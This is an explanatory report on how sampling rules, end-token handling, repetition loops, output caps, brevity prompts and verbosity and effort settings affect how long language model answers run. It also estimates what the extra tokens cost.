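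Plain sampling picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so a list with a 4% chance of stopping after each item has 25 items on average (1/0.04).

Before picking a token, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the tokens that were already likely, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. In the example, the odds of continuing are 24 to 1, and temperature changes them to 24^(1/T) to 1. The average number of items is therefore 1 + 24^(1/T).

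Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If a model assigns 96% probability to starting another item and 4% to the end token after every item, greedy decoding never ends the list.

The remaining rules discard unlikely tokens and then sample from the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, the token that starts the next item reaches that total by itself, so the software discards the end token. Min-p, a newer rule, keeps only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

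| Rule | Chance of stopping after each item | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 4% | 25 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 10.7% | 9 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.1% | 95 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.17% | 577 |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | never stops |
| Top-k with k = 2 or more | 4% | 25 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0% | never stops |
| Top-p 0.97 | 4% | 25 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 0% | never stops |

Top-p can greatly magnify a small difference between two models. If one model gives the end token a 12% probability after each item and another gives it 8%, plain sampling produces lists that average about 8 items for the first model and 12 or 13 for the second. Under top-p 0.9, the first model's lists still average about 8 items, but the second model's lists never end.

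The order in which software applies temperature and discards tokens can also affect whether a list ends. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, note that three common programs for running models (HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first, while llama.cpp discards tokens first by default. At temperature 1.5 with top-p 0.9, applying temperature first lowers the chance of continuing after each item to 89%, so the end token stays available and the list averages 9 items. If the software discards tokens first, it removes the end token before temperature can raise its probability, and the list never stops.

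In practice, these rules discard nearly every candidate token. Roush and colleagues logged how many tokens each rule kept per step while ten open models wrote long texts at temperature 1. The median was two for top-p 0.9 and one for min-p 0.1. Discarding tokens affects length only at the few points where the answer could reasonably end.

### When the probabilities change

The same rules can also shorten an answer. If the model assigns the end token a 96% probability after a complete reply, temperature 0.7 raises that to 99%, and greedy decoding stops at once. A model that has learned to stop after giving all ten requested tips will do so under almost any sampling rule. Lower temperatures and top-p lengthen an answer only where the model would probably continue but has a small chance of stopping.

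For a list never to end, the probability of stopping must also stay low. Suppose it starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point with each item, as it might when a topic runs out. Plain sampling then gives about 10 items on average. Top-p sampling at 0.9 discards the end token for the first seven items, which raises the average to 13 or 14. Greedy decoding ends the list only when stopping becomes more likely than continuing, after about 48 items.

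A model can also end a list by writing a closing sentence, after which the end token may be very probable. To keep the list going, the software would have to discard the start of that sentence as well.

### The proof that text may never end

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proved that this problem can occur in a full language model, not just in a simplified list. If the stopping probability never falls below a fixed ξ > 0, the chance that plain sampling is still going after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^t. This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the text is certain to end.

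They then constructed a network that meets this condition but always ranks the end token last. A sampling rule that discards even if only the lowest-ranked token can never pick the end token, so it produces infinite text every time, even though the model gives infinite text a probability of zero.

The proof shows only that such a model can exist, so the researchers also measured how often real models failed to stop. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and had it continue them with greedy decoding. It reached the 500-token limit without stopping in 37.9% of cases.

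One of their remedies is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. In the list example, this restores the 4% chance of stopping under top-p 0.9 and brings the average back to 25 items. It doesn't help greedy decoding, which has only one candidate. For that, they built a "self-terminating" version of GPT-2 whose stopping probability can only rise as the text grows. All its continuations ended within the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

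A stopping probability that can only rise is a poor fit for language. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, give the example of "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A model should consider stopping after "boy", but once it has written the comma, the stopping probability should drop again. Their version allows this by setting

stopping probability at token t = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − ε)^t

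where s is the network's own estimate at that point and ε is a small constant. The stopping probability can rise and fall, but it can't go below 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which slowly approaches 1.

With ε = 0.00001, this minimum is only 1% after 1,000 tokens and doesn't reach 50% until about 69,000. That explains why the share of greedy continuations still going at 1,000 tokens fell only from 27% to 23%, less than the variation between training runs. With ε = 0.0005, the minimum at 1,000 tokens is 39% and the share fell to 7%, but predictions became slightly worse.

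When Choi and colleagues also tried other sampling rules on the ordinary GPT-2, top-p 0.2 left 25% of continuations unfinished at 1,000 tokens, top-p 0.4 left 14%, and top-k with k = 2 left almost none. So the end token must often have been the second most likely token, with a high enough probability to be picked eventually.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 was continuing encyclopedia text rather than answering requests, and the top-p values were far below the 0.9 or 0.95 used in more recent experiments.

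### Repetition loops in reasoning models

The clearest recent cases of sampling rules causing runaway generation come from reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

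| Model | Looping responses, greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping fell as temperature rose and mostly disappeared at the higher settings. Because the researchers changed only the temperature for each model, this is good evidence that greedy decoding contributes to the loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid this problem.

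But decoding can't explain why one model loops in 76% of its responses and another in 4%. The two OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B's answers, and the smaller one looped more than seven times as often as its teacher under the same sampling rule. Pipis and colleagues therefore think the underlying cause is imperfect learning.

The paper illustrates this with a choice between making progress and going back to the start. Suppose the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and goes back 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right next step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five steps 14%. Going back is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. With plain sampling, the student goes back only 30% of the time, as the teacher does, but it still often takes a wrong step.

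Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on a puzzle of this kind, finding the right path through a diagram. Raising the temperature to 1 stopped the loops, but responses still averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.7 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would need. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 models wrote more than their teacher on the AIME problems, even at temperatures where they rarely looped.

While working on a problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, while QwQ-32B never did, although it didn't always reach the right answer.

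Each repetition in a loop makes the next one more probable, so the loop becomes harder to leave. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes this feedback and says that greedy decoding can continue the loop until a token limit ends it.

Most models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems, and its responses suggest why. It often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." It reached this point more often on easy problems. This is similar to the endless list, since the model has finished its task but doesn't stop.

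Loops are much less common in some models that answer without reasoning first. Phi-4, the chat model that Phi-4-reasoning was built on, barely looped on the same problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looped more, but still less than the reasoning model with the same architecture.

Newer models still loop. When Roush and colleagues ran small reasoning models with greedy decoding on competition mathematics, 50% to 61% of the responses ended in a loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found loops in 15.6% of texts from a 4-billion-parameter model and 4.5% of texts from a 35-billion-parameter model given the same prompts and sampling rule.

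Loops are also more likely when a model writes past the point where it would have stopped. Roush and colleagues switched off the end token and forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens. At temperature 1, the text ended in a loop 95% to 100% of the time under top-p, min-p and three similar rules, and 41% of the time under plain sampling. In a second test, nine of the models could stop but were prompted to continue whenever they did, and the loop rate under top-p fell from 95% to 50%. When models were asked for texts of at least 2,000 words and could stop on their own, 90% to 93% of the results were coherent and free of such loops.

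Raising the temperature further is a poor way to end lists sooner. A Qwen3.5-9B coding agent using top-p 0.9 fixed 36 of 100 software problems at temperature 1 but only one at 1.5, because unlikely tokens kept corrupting its commands.

### Repetition penalties

Software can also penalize repetition, most simply by lowering the score of every token that has already appeared. This could shorten a bulleted list, because the penalty applies to the line breaks and bullet markers that each item reuses but not to the end token, which hasn't yet appeared in the answer. But if the software also counts tokens from earlier in the conversation, where an end token closes each message, the penalty could make the model less likely to stop.

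DRY, which stands for "don't repeat yourself", penalises only tokens that would extend a repeated sequence. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) gives the penalty as

λ × β^(n − L)

where n is the length of the sequence that the token would extend, L is the length allowed without a penalty, and λ and β set the strength. The software subtracts the result from the token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. With λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2, the penalty is 1.4 for a match of three tokens and 70 for a match of ten.

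In the list example, subtracting about 3.2 from the logit of the token that starts the next item would make stopping as likely as continuing. But that token is often a line break. DRY exempts line breaks and asterisks by default because normal formatting repeats them, so it would usually leave the chances of continuing and stopping at 96% and 4%.

DRY doesn't stop every loop either. In one test of an 8-billion-parameter model, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* recorded 34 loops despite DRY, all of which ran to the output limit. With a modified version that also counts repetitions, the model produced seven loops, none of which reached the limit. A penalty with a fixed maximum can't break a loop if the model favors repetition by more than that maximum.

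Removing repetition may only replace it with other unnecessary text. In the experiment with the end token switched off, DRY cut the loop rate from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but judged text quality changed by no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Roush and colleagues conclude that DRY made the text more varied without improving it.

### End tokens the software doesn't recognise

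A sampling rule can prevent the software from picking the end token, and a configuration error can make the software ignore that token even after picking it. The software has a list of tokens that end an answer. If the model's end token isn't on that list, the software adds it to the text like any other token and keeps generating. The model may then start a second answer or write the user's next message.

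Software could easily miss a model's end token when a developer reuses settings from an earlier version of the model. For example, the end token that K2-Horizon-7B used most often changed during training, so software that checked only for the old one would miss most of the end tokens the finished model produces.

An error in the chat template could have a similar effect. The template consists of special tokens that the software puts around each message to show who wrote it and where it ends. If the software omits the tokens used in training, the model may continue the request as if it were ordinary text.

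The two kinds of failure need different repairs. If a model gives a high probability to an end token that the software ignores, adding that token to the software's list of stop tokens should fix the problem. This change does little for a model that almost never generates the token, such as the Qwen3 student in the distillation experiment by Yang, Yu and colleagues.

Attackers sometimes suppress the end token deliberately to raise a provider's costs, but BenchOverflow's prompts are ordinary requests that don't rely on this.

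### How much decoding explains

In the list example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6, the two ends of the usual recommended range, raises the average list length from 25 items to about 200. The effect measured in real answers is much smaller.

In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about COVID-19 treatments at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Average response length stayed between 150.9 and 152.1 tokens when the models answered from memory. When they answered from supplied articles, it ranged from 259.5 to 268.9 tokens, a difference of less than 4%. However, the standard prompts prohibited bullet points, so the experiment provides little evidence about lists.

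The effect may be small because finished chat models give nearly all the probability to one next token. If a model gives the end token a 99.9% probability at the end of a paragraph and almost none before it, the text will stop in the same place under every sampling rule. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared stories from versions of OLMo at temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and top-p values from 0.85 to 1. Temperature made an appreciable difference only for the version that had gone through instruction tuning but no later training, and top-p had no consistent effect. However, the comparison measured how similar the stories were, not how long they were.

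Answers differ far more in length between models under the same settings. *CASTILLO* (2025), a collection of answer lengths from several models, found that the average varied by several hundred tokens between models even with fixed sampling settings, so these differences must come mostly from the models.

BenchOverflow can't separate the two causes, because Feiglin and colleagues didn't vary the decoding settings. They acknowledge that length "can fluctuate substantially as a function of temperature". The commercial providers' defaults also include top-p, top-k and repetition penalties, any of which could have affected the results.

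Their results for the six open models may even be evidence against the decoding explanation. They ran these models at temperature 1. If the software also discarded no tokens, it was using plain sampling, so the long answers came from the models' own stopping probabilities and decoding added only random variation. In the list example, a lower temperature would have produced longer lists, so running the open models at 1 could have made them look less prone to overflow than they are at commonly recommended settings.

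Feiglin and colleagues don't report top-p or top-k values for these runs, so it is unclear which values applied. Developers often publish default values with their models, and Pipis and colleagues used such defaults in their tests. If BenchOverflow's software applied a top-p of 0.95, it would have discarded the end token wherever the model gave continuing a probability of at least 95%.

One could test this directly by running one open model on the same list requests at several temperatures and top-p values, and recording the probability of stopping after every item. Decoding settings could change list length a great deal if that probability is usually between about 1% and 20%, but they would rarely matter if it is nearly always close to 0% or 100%.

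## Output limits, brevity instructions and verbosity settings

An output cap cuts off an answer that gets too long, but it doesn't make a model write more briefly. Unless somebody writes the cap into the prompt, it isn't part of the model's input and doesn't change the probability of the end token.

### How caps cut answers off

Suppose a model has a constant 0.25% chance of stopping at each token, so its answers average 400 tokens. A cap of 400 tokens lowers the average to 253 but cuts off 37% of the answers. A model that fitted its answers to the limit would finish nearly all of them.

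The damage done by a token cap depends on where the important part of the answer is. DeepSeek-V3.2 named Fleming within its first twenty words, so a 50-token cap would have kept the answer and removed nearly all the padding, though it would have cut off a sentence partway through. A worked solution to a maths problem usually ends with the result, so the same cap would lose the answer. When Qwen3-8B hit an 8K-token cap on competition mathematics, most of the unfinished responses had only needed more tokens.

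Caps are harder to set for models that reason before replying. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the effort setting, describes the cap as a hard limit on thinking and reply combined, and the thinking counts even when the user never sees it. If the cap is 4,096 tokens and the model uses 3,900 on reasoning, 196 are left for the reply. A developer who lowers the cap to get shorter replies may therefore get no reply at all. Anthropic recommends large caps at high effort levels, and it recommends the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens for coding agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5.

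A limit can change what a model writes if the model is trained with it or given it as input. During training, DAPO penalizes answers that come close to the cap. Anthropic offers "task budgets", which give Claude an advisory number of tokens for a long task so that it can adjust its work to fit.

### Required and optional caps

Feiglin and colleagues write that maximum-token limits are "often absent, loosely enforced, or applied through ad hoc truncation", but developers must set one when they send a request to Claude. Anthropic's *Create*, the reference page for sending Claude a message, lists the limit without the "optional" label that other parameters carry, and AWS's *Request and Response* marks it as required for developers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Developers choose the number, which can be as high as 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude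 Platform release notes* (2026).

OpenAI's interface doesn't require a cap on output length. The sample requests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* set no cap and still return complete answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's maximum output as 128,000 tokens, so the response to an uncapped request could presumably run that long.

At this size, the cap has no effect on an answer of a few hundred tokens. It limits how long a repetition loop or a list of 1,250 riddles can run, but it can't be the reason a model adds 300 words about penicillin.

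Developers can also no longer change some other decoding settings. The October 2026 version of Claude's interface rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's *API versions*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons before answering. Developers who want shorter replies from these models have to rely mainly on the prompt and any length settings the provider offers.

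### A one-sentence reminder

The simplest prompt for reducing verbosity is a request to be brief. Feiglin and colleagues added the sentence "Please provide a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration." to every prompt in their benchmark and changed nothing else. They describe the sentence as coming before the prompt, but in their formula it comes after. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each response to the ordinary prompts was a full answer, a partial answer or no answer.

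| Model | Mean tokens, no reminder | Mean tokens, reminder | Full answers, no reminder | Full answers, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 465 | 150 | 62.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 453 | 146 | 62.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 454 | 148 | 64.0% | 53.2% |
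| Gemma-3-4B | 950 | 70 | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 796 | 108 | 88.5% | 54.8% |

GPT-5's share of full answers did not fall, but it also shortened its output the least, and much of what remained may have been hidden reasoning. Among the other eight models, those that cut more had larger drops in full answers. Claude Sonnet, both Llamas and Gemma-2-9B cut their answers by about two thirds, and their share of full answers fell by 11 to 16 percentage points. Gemini, Gemma-3-4B and both Qwens cut theirs by 86% to 93%, and their share fell by 34 to 45 points.

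Nearly all of the drop in full answers came from answers becoming partial. The share of answers that failed to address the request never rose by more than 1.7 percentage points. Feiglin and colleagues conclude that the reminder mainly removes supporting detail.

However, the judge's prompt, as printed, leaves out the user's request, as does the prompt for judging refusals. The answer "1889" alone doesn't show whether the user asked for the year the Eiffel Tower opened or for an essay about it. Longer answers often restate the question, which makes them easier to recognise as complete. Some of the short answers marked as partial may therefore have been what the user wanted, in which case the table exaggerates the harm done by the reminder. The judge could also mark a fluent answer to the wrong question as complete.

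The scores measure how complete an answer looks without the request. If the reminder removed useful content, scores should fall most for the models that shortened their answers most, but the same pattern would appear if the judge mistook short answers for incomplete ones. People checked 100 of the scores and largely agreed with them, but their agreement helps rule out that mistake only if they saw the requests. Scoring the saved answers again with the requests included would take little work and would largely show which explanation is right.

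The reminder also shortened answers to the benchmark's long requests. It worked well on role play and requests for endless writing, but poorly on token-heavy text. This makes sense because a story can end almost anywhere, while a table that spells out every number from 1 to 10,000 has fixed content. Models still apologised that some tasks would take too long, but when they promised a short version, they now gave one.

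### Length as a default

Adding the one-sentence reminder cut average length by 64% or more in eight of the nine models, though each model's weights, sampling settings and cap stayed the same. Those models could already write briefly, so their long answers to ordinary prompts were at least partly a default that the prompt can override. Sampling rules alone can't explain the long answers, since the same rules also produced the short ones.

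This fits the idea of a helpfulness prior quite well, if the prior is an assumption about what users want when they haven't said. But the experiment can't show which stage of training produced this prior. Long example answers, preference labels that favour length and rewards for covering points could each lead to a model that writes at length by default and briefly on request. The experiment also doesn't prove that the removed text was padding, since full answers became less common.

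The result also doesn't carry over to runaway generation. The Qwen3 student model that had almost stopped producing its end token would probably have kept writing no matter what the prompt said.

Borisov and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so in about half of its answers on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate, and they were more common where the model was uncertain. A model that doesn't know the answer may hedge or list several possibilities, and asking it to be concise doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

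### Stated lengths

An instruction to be "concise" doesn't specify how short an answer should be. The same reminder to be concise produced an average of 51 tokens from Gemini and 152 from Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends "clear and concrete length constraints" instead.

Models differ a great deal in how well they follow length limits. In MA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were given the same 3,000-word maximum, but Astra's briefs averaged well under it and Flash's averaged well over it. A developer therefore can't assume that a limit that works for one model will work for another. The averages don't show how many individual briefs broke the limit.

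Models also miss long targets, as Llama-3.2-3B did with many of its lists in BenchOverflow. Training can make models better at following length instructions on long tasks but worse on short ones, as it did in the LARFT experiments.

A model that obeys a limit can leave out content, as GPT-6 Astra did in MA-Bench. But unlike the reminder, a numerical limit lets the developer choose how much detail to give up.

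### Verbosity settings

OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting with GPT-5. It has three levels, and the default is medium. OpenAI describes the setting as a hint about how expansive the reply should be, and demonstrates it on GPT-5 mini by asking for a poem about a boy and his dog and a program that sorts a million random numbers.

| Setting | Poem, visible words (approx.) | Poem, output tokens | Sorting program, output tokens |
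|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 560 | 575 |
| Medium | 430 | 849 | 943 |
| High | 740 | 1,288 | 2,381 |

The poem's visible text nearly quadrupled from the low to the high verbosity setting, but the token count rose only 2.3-fold. At about 1.3 tokens per word, each run has roughly 300 tokens that don't appear in the poem. That would fit a constant amount of hidden reasoning and a setting that affects only the visible text.

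The user asked only for a program that sorts the numbers. At low verbosity, the model returned a plain script. At medium, the default, it added an introduction, a check that the numbers were in order, and notes suggesting another library. At high, it added a second sorting method, command-line options and usage examples. Switching from the default to low removed most of the detail the user hadn't requested.

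These are single runs on two prompts. OpenAI writes that the setting preserves correctness, but the demonstration doesn't measure that.

In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that GPT-5.1 receives the verbosity setting as a line of hidden instructions requesting a verbosity of 1, 2 or 5 on a ten-point scale. If this unconfirmed report is right, the setting is a brevity instruction that OpenAI adds for the developer. According to another message in the thread, low verbosity had no effect when reasoning was off.

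### Effort settings

Effort settings can affect how much a model writes, though that is not their main function. Recent Claude models have five effort levels, from low to max. The default is high on most of them and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and says it affects all the tokens in a response, including the visible text.

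On Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the effort setting "barely changes how long the model's replies are", and on Claude Opus 5 lowering it doesn't reliably shorten them. Anthropic tells developers to control reply length through the prompt on both models. Effort can still affect the text around an agent's actions. At lower levels, Claude tends to skip the preamble and confirm finished work tersely, while at higher levels it may explain its plan first and summarise its changes in detail.

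*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that in coding work, effort also affects how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking in with the user. OpenAI describes its own reasoning-effort setting more narrowly, as a way to get faster responses and use fewer reasoning tokens. A developer can therefore lower effort, pay for fewer tokens, and still get replies of about the same length.

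OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra "tends toward detailed, formatted responses" and often uses lists and tables to make them easy to scan. For applications that need plain prose, it suggests a prompt that asks for concise paragraphs and allows lists only when the items are parallel, sequential or easier to compare that way. So a leading model still tended to expand and itemise in late 2026, and its developer expected an instruction to reduce this.

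OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models produce better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Those tokens can include hidden reasoning, so the replies may not be shorter.

### What the extra words cost

Providers charge separately for input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes, including any hidden reasoning). Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for all the models in the table below.

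Suppose a service answers a million simple questions a month, and each answer contains 300 unnecessary words, as the penicillin answer did. That is about 400 tokens per answer, so

extra cost = number of answers × extra tokens per answer × price per token

For Claude Fable 5.2, this comes to 1,000,000 × 400 × $0.00004, or $16,000 a month. The Claude prices come from Anthropic, the GPT-6 prices from a list OpenAI published in autumn 2026, and the GPT-6.2 Astra price from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison page.

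| Model | Output price per million tokens | Monthly cost of the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $20,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $16,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $16,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $8,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $4,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $200 |

The same 300 words can take more or fewer than 400 tokens, depending on how a model divides text. Anthropic notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 produces more tokens for the same text than its predecessor, so a price per token doesn't translate directly into a price per word.

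A brevity reminder of about 14 tokens would add $112 a month to the input bill for Claude Fable 5.2. It pays for itself if it shortens the average answer by three tokens. The saving shrinks if answers become so short that users have to ask a second question.

Long answers also cost money after the model has written them. In an ordinary chat, the software resends the earlier messages to the model with every new one. Over five more turns, the 400 extra tokens become 2,000 input tokens. At Fable 5.2's standard price, these cost as much as writing the original 400 did. Caching, a discount for text the provider has recently processed, can greatly reduce this cost. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-6 Astra.

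The output cap limits the cost of very long answers. At $40 per million tokens, a 128,000-token answer costs $5.12, and a 5,000-token cap would limit that to $0.20. The cap would save nothing on the penicillin answers.

For those answers, the readers' time is probably worth more than the $16,000 bill. At 240 words a minute, 300 extra words take 75 seconds to read. If every user read them, a million answers a month would take up about 21,000 extra hours, which would be worth more than the bill if a reader's time is worth more than 77 cents an hour.
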